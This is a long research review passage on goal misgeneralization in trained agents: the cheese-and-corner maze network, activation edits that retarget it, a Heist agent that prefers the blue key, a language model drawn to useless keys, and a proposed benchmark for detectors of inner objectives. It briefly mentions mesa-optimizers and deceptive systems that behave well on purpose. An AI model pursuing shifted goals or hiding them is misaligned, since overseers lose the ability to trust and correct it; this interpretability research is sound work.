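The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so it's misleading to say simply that this network seeks the corner. Some of these visits may have been accidental, because the network samples its moves from a probability distribution and can take the wrong branch.

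The researchers used three distances to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these was larger. Together they predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that the mouse reaches the cheese. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, a forum post about the same project, reports similar figures from another analysis, in which the mouse reached the cheese 69.1% of the time and four distances predicted the outcome with 83.3% accuracy.

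Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the maze determines which it pursues. They also suggest that seeing cheese nearby activates the goal of reaching it, because straight-line distance seems to matter even after accounting for the number of steps. If the mouse were only trying to get its reward sooner, only the number of steps would matter.

The evidence for this last effect is rather weak. The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese is closely correlated with the number of steps between them (0.886), and leaving it out reduces accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%, while leaving out the distance from the cheese to the corner reduces it to 75.9%. In all thirteen networks trained with regions of 3 by 3 or larger, cheese was less attractive when it was further from the corner or more steps from the decision square. The straight-line distance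 had the expected effect in nine of these networks, no effect in three and the opposite effect in one.

The pull of the corner also didn't weaken steadily as the training region grew. Its coefficient was −1.94 for the network trained on the 3-by-3 region, −1.73 for the 15-by-15 one, and between −1.21 and −2.29 for the others. These regressions used only about 550 mazes each, and they measure how much the cheese's position matters, not how often the mouse gets it. Still, they give little support to the assumption that a larger region produces a network with proportionally more "cheese" in its goal.

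Even "cheese or corner" is too simple. In some mazes the mouse goes to neither, and in one it stands three squares from the cheese and then leaves for the corner. The researchers first treated such cases as exceptions to a mixture of two goals, but according to the forum post, this was a mistake and the agent's goals are richer. The behaviour might also come from a single rule, such as heading up and right unless there is cheese in a promising direction. The statistics predict the mouse's choices but don't show whether several goals or one complicated rule produces them.

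### Channels that track the cheese

Mini and colleagues next inspected the 128 channels about halfway through the network. Each is a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze. The researchers found eleven channels in which the positive activations moved with the cheese.

To test whether these channels affect behaviour by carrying the cheese's location, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. If the channels carry only that location, replacements from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing. Across 200 mazes, these replacements changed the most likely action at the decision square 11% of the time, compared with 40% for replacements from mazes with the cheese elsewhere. The channels therefore carry mainly the cheese's location, but also something else.

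A broader test showed a smaller contrast. Averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, replacements with the cheese in the same place changed the action probabilities by 0.88%, compared with 1.26% for random replacements. In eleven other channels chosen at random, the same two kinds of replacement changed them by 0.60% and 0.54%, respectively. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the contrast is weaker than they would expect if the original eleven channels carried only the cheese's location. However, many squares in a maze offer no real choice, which may dilute the average.

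### Moving the target with one activation

The researchers could also steer the mouse without retraining the network. They picked a location in the maze, found the matching point in channel 55, one of the eleven channels, and set the activation there to +5.5. This changed only one of the layer's 32,768 activations, but in many mazes the mouse then went towards the chosen location and ignored the real cheese.

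To measure how well this works, they removed the cheese and calculated a score for every open square. If the shortest path to a square takes t steps, and pᵢ is the probability that the network takes the correct action at step i, the score is

(p₁ · p₂ · … · pₜ)^(1/t)

The score is the geometric mean of the probabilities along a path, so long paths don't score lower just for being long. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when the researchers edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers hadn't found.

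These scores are average probabilities of taking the correct action at each step, not the share of cases in which the edit works. A mouse that took the correct action with probability 0.647 at every step would complete a ten-step path without a mistake only about 1.3% of the time, or about 2.6% of the time at 0.695. But the mouse can recover from a wrong turn, and the average combines easy squares with hard ones, so the mouse may reach many targets far more often than this.

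Retargeting works reliably in the upper right of the maze and less well elsewhere. A target's score falls with its distance from the path between the start and the top-right corner. Part of the high score near that path comes from the network's existing tendency to go that way, so the researchers also compared the scores with those of the unedited network, this time editing the seven most effective channels. The edit raised the score at every distance from the path, so it does more than exploit that tendency. But it doesn't overcome the tendency, and the mouse sometimes ignores a distant edited location just as it ignores distant cheese.

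### A changed goal or imaginary cheese?

Mini and colleagues describe the eleven channels as representations of a goal. A more modest interpretation is that the channels encode where the cheese is, and that the edit makes the network respond to cheese that isn't there. The mouse would then have, so to speak, the same goal as before and a false belief about the maze.

Another of their experiments supports this interpretation. They recorded the network's activations at the start of a maze with and without the cheese, and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting it from the activations throughout the maze made the mouse much less likely to choose the cheese. In many mazes, though not in a few others, the mouse behaved just as it did when there was no cheese. Adding the vector had no effect on its choices. This would make sense if the vector signals that cheese is present, because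 the network already has that information when the maze contains cheese. If the vector set how strongly the network steers the mouse toward cheese, we would expect adding it to make the mouse choose the cheese more often.

The channels are therefore more like the target detectors in the Sokoban network than a criterion for choosing between plans. They show where information about the cheese enters the computation, but not how the network weighs the cheese against the corner.

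The researchers know even less about how the network represents the corner. They made a "top-right vector" by recording how the activations changed when they edited a maze so that the mouse could reach a higher point at the top right. Adding this vector drew the mouse towards the corner, but subtracting it didn't reduce the attraction. A detector that found the eleven channels and labelled the network as cheese-seeking would have identified the training objective but missed the shift.

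### Why the answer is only partly known

Researchers know the reward, where the cheese was in training, and how the agent behaves in thousands of new mazes. This evidence rules out "always go to the cheese" and "always go to the corner" as descriptions of the 5-by-5 network, but it doesn't identify an inner objective, and the network may not have one.

A behavioural test can't settle whether the maze network plans. Langosco and colleagues used a 20-by-20 grid to test their method of comparing a goal-seeking explanation of behaviour with a fixed-rule explanation. For paths that imitated the corner-seeking mouse, the method gave a 99.99% probability that the path came from a goal-directed agent. For paths that imitated an agent that had lost its ability to navigate, the probability was 6.7%. But the corner-seeking paths came from a program that took the shortest route to a fixed square, not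 from a trained network. The fixed rules in the comparison also responded only to the kind of square directly ahead, so a network could do better than them by using a more complicated rule, without planning.

It is not known whether the maze network plans. It finds its way through mazes with many branches, so it must compute something about where each branch leads. Retargeting is further evidence of planning, because the edit supplies only a location and the network computes the turns. But a network can compute the next turn towards a location without representing the turns after it.

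The network has no memory, so it would have to make any plan from scratch before each move, as the Sokoban network without memory seems to do.

The probes and edits used on Sokoban would work here too. They would be most useful at the decision squares, where they could show whether the network represents its turn towards the cheese or the corner while the mouse is still far away. If it does, researchers could study a plan in an agent whose target is known to have shifted, which they have not been able to do with Sokoban or chess.

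Until then, a detector that outputs "cheese" or "corner" for this network is neither right nor wrong. A fairer test would be whether it predicts the mouse's choices in new mazes more accurately than the 82.4% achieved using three distances.

### Changing how often the two goals conflict

Abdel Sadek and colleagues later built a similar maze game, Cheese in the Corner, in which the cheese is usually in the top left corner. They varied the share of training levels with the cheese elsewhere from 0.001% to 10%, which gives finer control than changing the size of the region where the cheese can appear. They then tested the agents on levels with the cheese away from the corner.

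With ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels, agents kept seeking the corner until about 10% of the levels placed the cheese elsewhere. That is surprisingly high, given that 2% greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun. In a version where the cheese normally sits on a dish and the rival goal is to reach the dish, about 1% was enough. The share needed evidently depends on the game and the rival goal, so researchers can't choose a percentage in advance and assume it will produce a particular target.

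Training that favours levels with high regret needed fewer distinguishing levels. In Cheese in the Corner, every version tested worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The strongest version could make small edits to levels and had access to the best possible return on each one. It worked at every nonzero share tested. With no distinguishing levels, this kind of training could still succeed, but only if its edits could move the cheese out of the corner.

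The researchers also moved the cheese around a single maze. Agents trained with more distinguishing levels reached the cheese in more of its possible positions. This suggests that the target shifts gradually from corner to cheese. Intermediate agents pursue the cheese in some places and not in others, much like the 5-by-5 network.

The target can also change during a single training run. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, studied a simplified version of the game with no inner walls. They started from a theory of an idealised learner that weighs a policy's performance against its complexity. After n episodes, this learner favours the kind of policy with the lowest value of

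n · G + λ · log n

Here G is the policy's average regret, and λ, the local learning coefficient, measures its complexity. The first term grows faster than the second, so a simple policy with high regret can be favored early in training but not later. Suppose that the cheese-seeking policy has 0.01 less regret than the corner-seeking policy, but a λ that is 100 higher. The learner switches to seeking the cheese when n / log n reaches 10,000, after about 117,000 episodes. If training stops before then, the agent seeks the corner.

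It isn't known how closely the training of real networks follows this theory, so Elliott and colleagues tested its general prediction that regret should fall in steps while complexity rises. Their grid has 121 open squares and only 14,520 arrangements of mouse and cheese, so they could calculate the policy's regret exactly. In the main experiment, they placed the cheese at random in 60% of levels and in the top-left corner in the rest. The agents typically went through three phases:

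| Phase | What the mouse does | Average complexity estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever it is | 28 |
| 2 | Goes to the corner, passing through the cheese if it is on a shortest route | 126 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest route to the cheese | 329 |

The estimates come from 25 training runs and vary considerably in the later phases, with standard deviations of 47 and 85. The researchers chose these settings because these most often produced all three phases. Under some other settings, agents skipped phase 2 and went straight from phase 1 to seeking the cheese.

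For a while, agents ignored the cheese even though it was in a random place in most of their training levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues needed random placement in only about 10% of levels to avoid this by the end of training, but they used a different training algorithm and harder mazes. The agent's target depends on how long training lasts as well as on the share of such levels.

Phase 1 is useful for testing detectors because the mouse reliably ends up in the corner without needing a goal. Its policy is almost the same on every square, whatever the board looks like, and the outer walls stop the mouse in the corner. Someone who watched only where the mouse ended up might conclude that its objective was to reach the corner, but a detector's report of this as an inner objective would be a false positive.

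The later phases provide more evidence about targets than about planning, because on an open grid the mouse can take a shortest route to the cheese by heading roughly toward it, without looking ahead. To study planning and a shifted target together, researchers would need to train an agent in mazes with inner walls, save copies of it during training, and look for plans in the copies from before and after the target shifted.

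## Keys and locks: subgoals pursued after they stop mattering

The mouse learned to go to the corner of the maze because the cheese was always there in training, although being in the corner did nothing to produce the reward. A key that opens a treasure chest, by contrast, helps produce a reward, so we can expect training to make an agent seek keys. The agent may then keep seeking keys when there are no chests left to open.

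Subgoals are often easier to pursue than the goal they serve. Langosco and colleagues cite Singh and colleagues, who observed that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when trained on a proxy. Similarly, evolution selects for descendants, but people tend to care more about things like food and love than about having as many children as possible.

### A game with too few keys

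In 2019, Hubinger suggested that researchers create a mesa-optimizer in order to study it. A few days later, Matthew Barnett proposed a game for this purpose on the AI Alignment Forum, and Langosco and colleagues credit him with the idea. An agent walks around a maze containing keys and chests. It picks up any key it touches, and each key can open any one chest. The agent gets a reward for each chest it opens and nothing for the keys.

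In a level with K keys and C chests, the agent can open at most min(K, C) chests. Barnett wanted training levels with far more chests than keys, so that each extra key would let the agent open one more chest. The agent wouldn't need to look for chests, because it would nearly always run into one on its way to the next key. In the test levels, keys would outnumber chests, and any key beyond the first C would be useless. Barnett hoped the agent would learn the simple goal of collecting as many keys as possible and keep pursuing it in the test levels.

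He suggested testing the agent in a much larger maze than any it had trained in. If it collected plenty of keys there but opened few chests, incompetence could not explain the result. He also wanted to compare it with two hand-programmed agents, one optimal at collecting keys and one optimal at opening chests.

One commenter thought the plan might fail if the agent could see the whole maze. The agent would probably learn to go to the nearest key and then the nearest chest, a strategy that also works when keys are plentiful. An agent that saw only the five-by-five patch around it would have to explore, and might learn to grab every key in sight. Another commenter extended Barnett's comparison with human evolution, in which people still crave calories that are no longer scarce. Sunlight and company were once abundant, and many people who now lack them make little effort to get them. Chests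 in the test levels would be similar, since the agent never had to learn to look for them.

### Would a key collector be a mesa-optimizer?

Vlad Mikulik, who co-wrote the 2019 paper about learned optimization with Hubinger, liked the proposal but wasn't sure that collecting keys would be enough to show mesa-optimization, because the agent's policy might be too simple. He thought a working demonstration would still be useful, because people would have a concrete agent to disagree about.

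Someone else asked why mesa-optimization mattered here, since an agent that stays capable while pursuing the wrong goal is dangerous whether or not it searches internally. The reply was that the demonstration would be worth having as a failure of inner alignment, but that such a failure doesn't necessarily involve a mesa-optimizer.

Langosco and colleagues also distinguish goal misgeneralization from misaligned mesa-optimization, though they note that the two may become equivalent if mesa-optimization is defined broadly enough. In the comments on a later forum post, *trying to make a treacherous mesa optimizer*, someone who believes they wrote the paper's disclaimer about mesa-optimization says they now see the question as a matter of definition. They think it reasonable to call an agent an optimizer if it reliably solves mazes, even if it does no explicit search.

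The broader definition counts any agent that reliably succeeds as an optimizer. This is harmless when the topic is risk, but it is less useful for finding an inner objective, because the objective may be no more than a description of the agent's behaviour. Under the narrower definition, the objective is the criterion a network uses to compare options, so researchers can look for that comparison and edit it.

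### The experiment

Langosco and colleagues adapted the game from Heist, a maze game in the same collection as CoinRun. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The network had no memory of earlier images.

In the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. The top right of the screen shows the keys the agent already holds, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to reach those, leaving chests unopened.

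If time didn't matter, an agent could collect surplus keys without losing any reward. Suppose its inner objective gives one point for each key collected and one for each chest opened. In a training level with four keys and eight chests, its best plans involve collecting every key and opening four chests, which also earns the most training reward. In a test level with eight keys and four chests, its best plans still involve opening all four chests, but also collecting four useless keys.

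Training discounted rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a 50-step detour before the last chest reduces that chest's value by only about 5%. The agent loses much more if it runs out of time or never returns to the chests. Langosco and colleagues report that it earned much less in the test levels than in the training levels. That comparison is hard to interpret because they give the ratio of keys to chests but not how many chests a perfect agent could have opened in each kind of level. Barnett's hand-programmed chest opener would have provided that baseline, but Langosco and colleagues don't report a comparison with one.

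The inventory mistake is better evidence about the agent's target. An agent that sought keys only to open chests would have no reason to chase keys it already held. The target seems to be anything that looks like a key. Training probably did little to correct this, because there were so many chests that the agent would usually have used each key soon after finding it.

Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's behavioural objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. A commenter on the forum version of their work suggested "collect all the keys and then open all the chests" instead. The two descriptions imply different behaviour once the agent has every key, provided it doesn't get stuck on its inventory. We can't tell from either description whether the agent compares plans. It might behave in much the same way if it just headed for the nearest thing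 that looks like a key and opened any chest on the way.

### Heist without the locks

A master's student at the University of Cape Town has since looked inside an agent trained on the original Heist game, in which the agent has to steal a gem behind three locks, coloured blue, green and red. It must open the locks in order and scores only for the gem (*EnvGen*, 2024). The order is the same in every level, although the colours of the walls and background vary, according to *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (2023). That paper's method for discovering intermediate achievements raised a standard training algorithm's score on Heist from 29.6 to 71.0, which gives a sense of how much subgoals can help an agent learn.

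The student used a small image-processing network with five convolutional layers, compared with fifteen in the cheese agent. It trained for about 800 million steps on an unlimited supply of levels and mastered the game. Some levels had fewer than three keys, and in those with none, the agent walked to the gem.

The student then built a cross-shaped maze with no locks and put the three keys and the gem in separate arms. The agent could go straight to the gem, but it took the blue key first about 93% of the time. An agent indifferent to the order would do so about a quarter of the time. An objective of collecting every key in any order doesn't fit either, since blue would then come first in only about a third of trials.

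The target has therefore shifted in a way researchers can measure, plausibly because the locks enforced the same order throughout training. With only one trained network, though, the preference for blue might partly reflect how easily the network detects that colour. Training another network with the lock colours swapped would settle this.

### Changing the agent's choice

The student could change which item the agent pursued by adding the same number to every activation in a layer. The network's convolutional layers run from conv1a (earliest) to conv4a (latest).

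| Layer | Number added | First item collected |
|---|---|---|
| conv4a | 0 | Blue key, 93% |
| conv4a | +4.8 | Green key, 94% |
| conv4a | −5.8 | Red key, 52% |
| conv2a | +0.30 | Red key, 75% |
| conv2a | +0.40 | Gem, 12.2% |

Edits to conv1a were best at sending the agent to the gem, but even these worked only 50% of the time.

One channel in conv4a suggests why adding a constant has this effect. At the start of an episode, its average activation was −12.6, with the most negative values in parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit. Each time the agent collected an item, nearby values rose towards zero, and the average eventually reached −0.8. Raising all the activations therefore gives the rest of the network input similar to what it receives when the agent has already made some progress, and the green key comes after the blue one.

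This explanation covers only some of the results. If the activations were a simple progress counter, larger positive numbers in conv4a should have sent the agent to the red key and then the gem. Instead, the red key became the most common choice when the student lowered the activations, and edits to that layer rarely sent the agent to the gem. The student can't fully explain this and had difficulty predicting which number would lead to which item.

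In another edit, the student set the activations to zero in three of the four arms, and in every trial the agent went to the remaining arm, although nothing blocked its way to the others. The agent still avoided the edited arms when the student shuffled the items. Editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough. The edit reliably controls where the agent goes, but it acts on locations rather than items, so it doesn't explain why the agent would otherwise choose the blue key.

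The student cautions that adding constants pushes the network outside its normal range of activations. Many edits to single channels also worked only at values beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activity. Such edits show how the network can respond, which may differ from how it normally picks a target. Setting activations to zero gives stronger evidence, because zero is within the normal range. Most of the results come from one saved copy of one network. The pattern of negative activations also appeared in other copies from the same training run, but the roles of individual channels changed between copies.

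### Reading the target

Probes identified the agent's current target with up to 99.3% accuracy, but predicted the direction it should move with at most 67.3% accuracy.

| What the probe predicts | conv1a | conv2a | conv3a | conv4a | fc1 | fc2 | fc3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current target | 20.0% | 96.6% | 99.3% | 97.6% | 87.5% | 76.8% | 20.4% |
| Direction of the next move | 25.1% | 42.7% | 63.6% | 51.7% | 62.9% | 67.3% | 21.1% |

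The student concludes that the network first identifies its target and then works out how to reach it. The scores fit that account, but 99.3% is weaker evidence than it seems, because the next target in ordinary levels depends entirely on which keys are left, and those are visible in the image. A probe could score highly by detecting the remaining keys, even if the network had no representation of a target. A researcher could test this by running the probe while an edit sends the agent to the green key with the blue key still in the maze. If the probe's output stayed at "blue", it would be tracking the contents of the maze.

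The direction probe predicts only one move, so it doesn't provide evidence of a plan. Its score is low in fc3, but if the network's actions depend on that layer, the layer must still contain some information about direction in a form that the probe can't decode.

The cheese agent had channels that mainly tracked the cheese. In the later layers of the Heist network, the same channels respond to all the keys and the gem, at different strengths. To check whether these channels were mixing several separate signals, the student trained sparse autoencoders, which try to break activations into simpler features, and found the same sharing. A detector that looked in those layers for a channel devoted to the blue key would probably find nothing, even though the agent nearly always goes for that key first.

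### Habit, ordered goals or a false belief

At least four explanations fit the preference for the blue key. The network may have a habit of heading for whichever remaining item comes first in the usual order. It may store an ordered list of goals and keep track of its place in the list. It may compare possible plans using an inner objective that values the keys themselves. Or it may still aim for the gem but wrongly predict that the gem is out of reach while any keys remain in the maze, which was true throughout training.

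The edits don't distinguish between these explanations. Making the maze look as if the agent has already taken the blue key would trigger the next step of a habit, move the agent along its list, or change its prediction about what it still needs, depending on which explanation is right.

Changing the distances would be more informative. If the agent took the gem from two steps away when the blue key was thirty steps away, it would seem to be weighing distance against some kind of value. A habit or a fixed list would be more likely if it went for the blue key at any distance. The student varied where the items were within each arm, so the roughly 7% of trials in which the agent didn't take the blue key first may already contain a clue.

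A researcher could also put the gem on the shortest route to the blue key and leave a slightly longer route around it. Taking the gem ends the level, so an agent that valued the keys and looked ahead would go around. An agent with a habit of heading for the blue key, or one that wrongly thought the gem was still locked away, would probably walk into the gem. Walking into the gem would be evidence against an inner objective that includes keys. Going around it would be weaker evidence for one, because the network might treat the gem as a wall until the keys are gone.

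## Training or finding planners with shifted targets

Nobody can settle whether the Heist agent values keys or just has a habit of collecting them, because there is no known answer to check against. This also makes it hard to evaluate a detector, meaning any method meant to determine whether a network optimises something, and what. Researchers need test planners whose objectives they already know, at least roughly. Some of those objectives must differ from what training rewarded, or a detector could score perfectly by always reporting the training objective.

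### Proposals so far

In his 2023 talk, Garriga-Alonso said he wanted to build toy models with rewards embedded in them and test whether interpretability probes could find those rewards. He would then try the probes on more realistic models and use the results to design better toy models. He had found it "very easy" to see how his first toy models planned, but had come to think the models were unrealistic. He expected a realistic network to store candidate plans alongside evaluations of them. He avoided language models because it seemed hard to probe for their goals, "whatever they are", and turned to Sokoban.

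The Sokoban network was more realistic because it learned to plan through training, but this also meant that nobody had built a known reward into it. *Pacing Outside the Box* presents it as a "model organism" for inner alignment, a system in which researchers can study the phenomenon they worry about. The post also criticizes the field for having many ideas for experiments but carrying out very few. The network is a good model organism for planning, but as far as anyone can tell, it puts the boxes where it was trained to put them.

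Other proposals come from online forums. *High-level interpretability*, a research agenda, argues that researchers may need to detect an AI's objectives internally because behaviour isn't enough to identify them, partly because a deceptive system might behave well on purpose. One researcher tried to isolate an objective in a network's weights. They trained a small agent on one reward, then trained it further on a different reward in the same environment, hoping that the change in weights would mostly be a change of objective. They then subtracted this change from the first agent's weights and briefly retrained the result. If the change had stored the new objective, the resulting agent should have tended to avoid the second reward, but it didn't. The extra training had probably changed the agent's policy as well as any objective, and reversing a change in weights doesn't necessarily reverse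 its effect.

*Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* proposes a more direct test, using a four-by-four grid with three keys and an obstacle. The plan is to transplant the "goal" part of a network that pursues blue keys into one that pursues red keys. If the second network then collected blue keys, that would be good evidence that the transplanted part is where the network stores its target.

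Nobody seems to have published a Sokoban planner with a deliberately shifted target. The Sokoban networks trained with different penalties for standing still don't qualify, because they were all rewarded for putting boxes on the targets.

### A language model in a grid world

The most thorough recent study of an agent's goal through both its behaviour and its internal representations uses a language model. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and told it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The model made more mistakes on larger grids and grids with more walls. Rotating or mirroring the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

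The researchers then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts. Of its few suboptimal moves in these grids, 75% went towards the key. In grids with two equally short paths, one with a useless key, it collected the key 67.3% of the time. We would expect an agent with no interest in keys to collect it about half the time, unless something else about the path attracted it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games.

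They also trained probes to reconstruct the map from the model's activations. On 11-by-11 grids, a small neural network probe identified 75.7% of squares correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The reconstructed maps were blurry, but they usually put the agent and the goal close to their true positions. The researchers used these maps to test whether the model's mistakes were consistent with how it appeared to represent the grid. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were suboptimal on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed one.

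That suggests many mistakes came from an inaccurate map rather than a different goal. But the figure needs a baseline, because two of the four directions are often optimal on an open grid, so a wrong move may be optimal by chance on almost any inaccurate map. In maze-like grids, where this should happen less often, the share was 37.4%.

Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves from its activations. With activations from after the model's written reasoning, it got the first move right 66.5% of the time. With activations from before the reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. But the evidence that the model uses this information is weak. Copying in activations from an altered grid changed the model's actions only when it was done in every layer at once.

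In this study the researchers know the model's assigned goal because they wrote it in the prompt. The model's attraction to keys departs slightly from that goal, and nobody deliberately introduced it. But Arghal and colleagues weren't trying to measure how well detectors work, and they had no set of models with different known goals.

### Why divergence costs certainty

Rewarding a planner for a different target can give it a known objective, but that objective still matches the training objective. If researchers reward the Sokoban network for putting boxes on blue tiles instead of the usual targets, in levels varied enough to rule out other explanations, they can be fairly sure that it aims for blue tiles. But it would then be aiming for what training rewards. The same would be true of a chess network trained to win by losing all its pieces, because the new rules would define its goal just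 as checkmate does in ordinary chess.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) ran a scored test of this kind on explanations of reinforcement learning agents in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life quickly. A hundred people saw explanations of the agents' decisions and had to say which goal each agent was pursuing.

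| Explanation shown | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of the rewards the agent expects | 34.9% |
| Description of the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| Image highlighting what influenced the next action | 22.5% |
| Guessing | 25% |

The best explanation was footage of the agent playing. When an agent pursues the goal it was trained on, watching it in its training environment is a reasonable way to identify that goal. A test that uses only such agents therefore can't show that a detector finds anything in a network's internals that an observer couldn't learn from the agent's behaviour.

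To get a target that differs from the trained one, researchers can let a proxy coincide with the trained target throughout training. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) compares this to an image classifier that can use the rule "white means dog" because it works for every training picture. But researchers then have to infer which rule the network learned, and it may not be the one they had in mind.

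Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, show that agents trained on the same task can learn different preferences. They simplified the maze game in which Langosco and colleagues had trained an agent to reach a yellow line, cutting training time per agent from about 40 hours to 40 minutes. They trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the training levels. When the agents could choose between a red line and a yellow gem, most strongly preferred the gem. When the line was green, many preferred the line and others still preferred the gem. Yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green, so an agent could learn to find the yellow line through either colour channel, and training did not favour either one.

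Their results also suggest that training many agents and picking out the unusual ones could turn up shifted targets that nobody planted. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. But the mazes were only five squares across and had no dead ends, so the agents had little need to plan.

Fine-tuning a network that already plans avoids that problem. Researchers could take the existing Sokoban network and briefly reward it for using different tiles. Its target would then differ from the original but still match the one rewarded in fine-tuning. They also couldn't tell whether the new objective had replaced the old one, since the network might have learned an exception for the fine-tuning levels. The change in weights would reveal little by itself, as the failed attempt to isolate an objective by subtracting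 weights shows.

Editing the Sokoban network by hand gives the clearest divergence between the targets it plans towards and the real ones, because researchers would know exactly what they had changed. They know which channels mark the targets, so they could make those channels mark bare squares near walls. They would also have to change the kernels that start chains of arrows at the targets in the image, or the network would keep planning routes to the real targets. But no training process would have produced the edited network, and a detector might respond only to signs of the editing.

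| Method | Divergence from the trained target | Certainty about the objective | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward a different tile | None | High, if the levels are varied | High |
| Let a proxy coincide with the target | Possible, but not guaranteed | Moderate, since it must be inferred from tests | High |
| Fine-tune on a new reward | Only from the original target | Moderate, since the old objective may survive | Moderate |
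| Edit the target detectors | Built in | High for the edit, lower for its side effects | Low |

A coinciding proxy seems the best basis for a benchmark, because it is the only one of these methods in which training itself can produce the mismatch. The other methods are useful for checking that a detector works at all, since a detector that can't find a target researchers wrote in by hand is unlikely to find one they have to infer.

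### An illustration: targets that always touch a wall

The following experiment is hypothetical. Suppose researchers train networks like the Sokoban one on levels where every target touches the outer wall. The target tile and the wall would then both be cues to where boxes belong, and a network might rely on only one of them, require both, or accept either.

Even when the targets are against the wall, the boxes in most levels could reach bare wall, where there is no target, sooner. The researchers therefore run A* on each candidate level with the success test altered to accept any square along the outer wall. They keep a level only if every plan that leaves a box against bare wall is longer than the shortest real solution. Inner walls make such levels easier to find because they can cut the boxes off from much of the outer wall. The researchers also have to reject levels that can be solved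 by pushing each box straight to the nearest wall, since a network wouldn't need to plan to solve them.

Each network has a control with the same architecture, starting weights and amount of training. The control trains on levels with solutions of similar length, but their targets can be anywhere and plenty of bare wall is within reach, so training penalises it for following the wall. If the two networks later behave differently, the placement of the targets is the likely cause, especially if the same difference appears in several pairs.

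Before measuring any targets, the researchers check that the networks still plan. They test whether extra thinking steps improve the solve rate, whether a probe can predict box movements better from the network's activations than from the board, and whether editing the decoded plan redirects the boxes. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) contains a checklist for emergent planning that they could draw on. It requires, for example, that the representations predict several future steps instead of only the next action, that the plan improves over successive rounds of computation, and that the agent revises a plan when its route turns out to be blocked. Some items, such as extending plans from both boxes and targets, describe one way of planning, so a network needn't meet them all. Before seeing the detector's results, the researchers exclude from the benchmark any network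 that fails the agreed checks.

The researchers then use two sets of distinguishing levels, each with one box left to place. In the first set, the target is in the open and bare wall is further away. In the second, bare wall is close to the box and a target is against the wall further away.

| Candidate objective | First set: box ends up on | Second set: box ends up on |
|---|---|---|
| Any target (the trained objective) | Target in the open | Target at the wall |
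| Any square at the outer wall | Bare wall | Bare wall |
| Only targets at the outer wall | Neither | Target at the wall |
| Any target or any square at the outer wall | Target in the open | Bare wall |

Each objective gives a different pair of results. The "neither" result could also mean that the network can't solve the level, so the researchers add control levels with equally long routes to targets at the wall, which every candidate objective favours.

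The researchers also have to allow for accidents. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek put an invisible object in their maze, an agent stepped on it about 20% of the time on its way to the yellow line. A Sokoban network may likewise leave boxes against walls by mistake, and the researchers can estimate how often from the siblings' results. They might label a network with an objective only if its behavior fits that objective in at least 80% of the levels in each set, and label the other networks "mixed". The maze networks trained with different cheese regions suggest that mixed cases could be common.

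A label obtained this way is partial ground truth. Training rules out some objectives and behaviour on the new levels rules out more, but neither proves what happens inside the network.

### Scoring a detector

The detector gets each network's weights and its activations on levels like those used in training. It must not have access to the distinguishing levels, because it could then get the right answer from where the boxes go.

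Suppose the benchmark contains 20 labelled networks. A detector that picks one of the four objectives at random gets 5 right on average. The probability that it gets at least 12 right is

P(X ≥ 12) = Σₖ₌₁₂²⁰ C(20, k) · 0.25ᵏ · 0.75²⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.001

By comparison, the probability of getting at least 9 right is about 0.04. A score of 12 would therefore be strong evidence that the detector isn't guessing at random, even though it would be wrong about 8 networks.

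The detector might do well, however, just by always giving the most common answer. If 14 of the 20 networks had learned to use any square at the outer wall, this strategy would score 14. The benchmark should contain about five networks with each objective, or at least compare the detector's score with the score from this strategy. The researchers should also report results for each objective separately. In the study by Towers and colleagues, for example, people who saw reward forecasts were right 50.5% of the time about the agent that tried to lose a life and did little better than chance on the others. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so people could identify it from the sign alone.

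To get five networks of each kind, the researchers would probably need several designs. For example, making the target tiles fainter might encourage networks to rely on the wall. But networks from one design are not independent tests, even with different random seeds, because they share levels and architecture and may well solve the problem in similar ways. A detector that happens to suit one may therefore suit them all.

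Suppose there are four designs with five networks each, and the detector is always right or wrong about all five networks of a design together. To score at least 12, it must then be right about at least three designs. A guesser would do this with probability about 0.05, compared with 0.001 if the networks were independent. Real networks would probably fall between complete dependence and complete independence. Researchers should therefore report the number of designs as well as the number of networks, and use additional computing time for new designs before new seeds.

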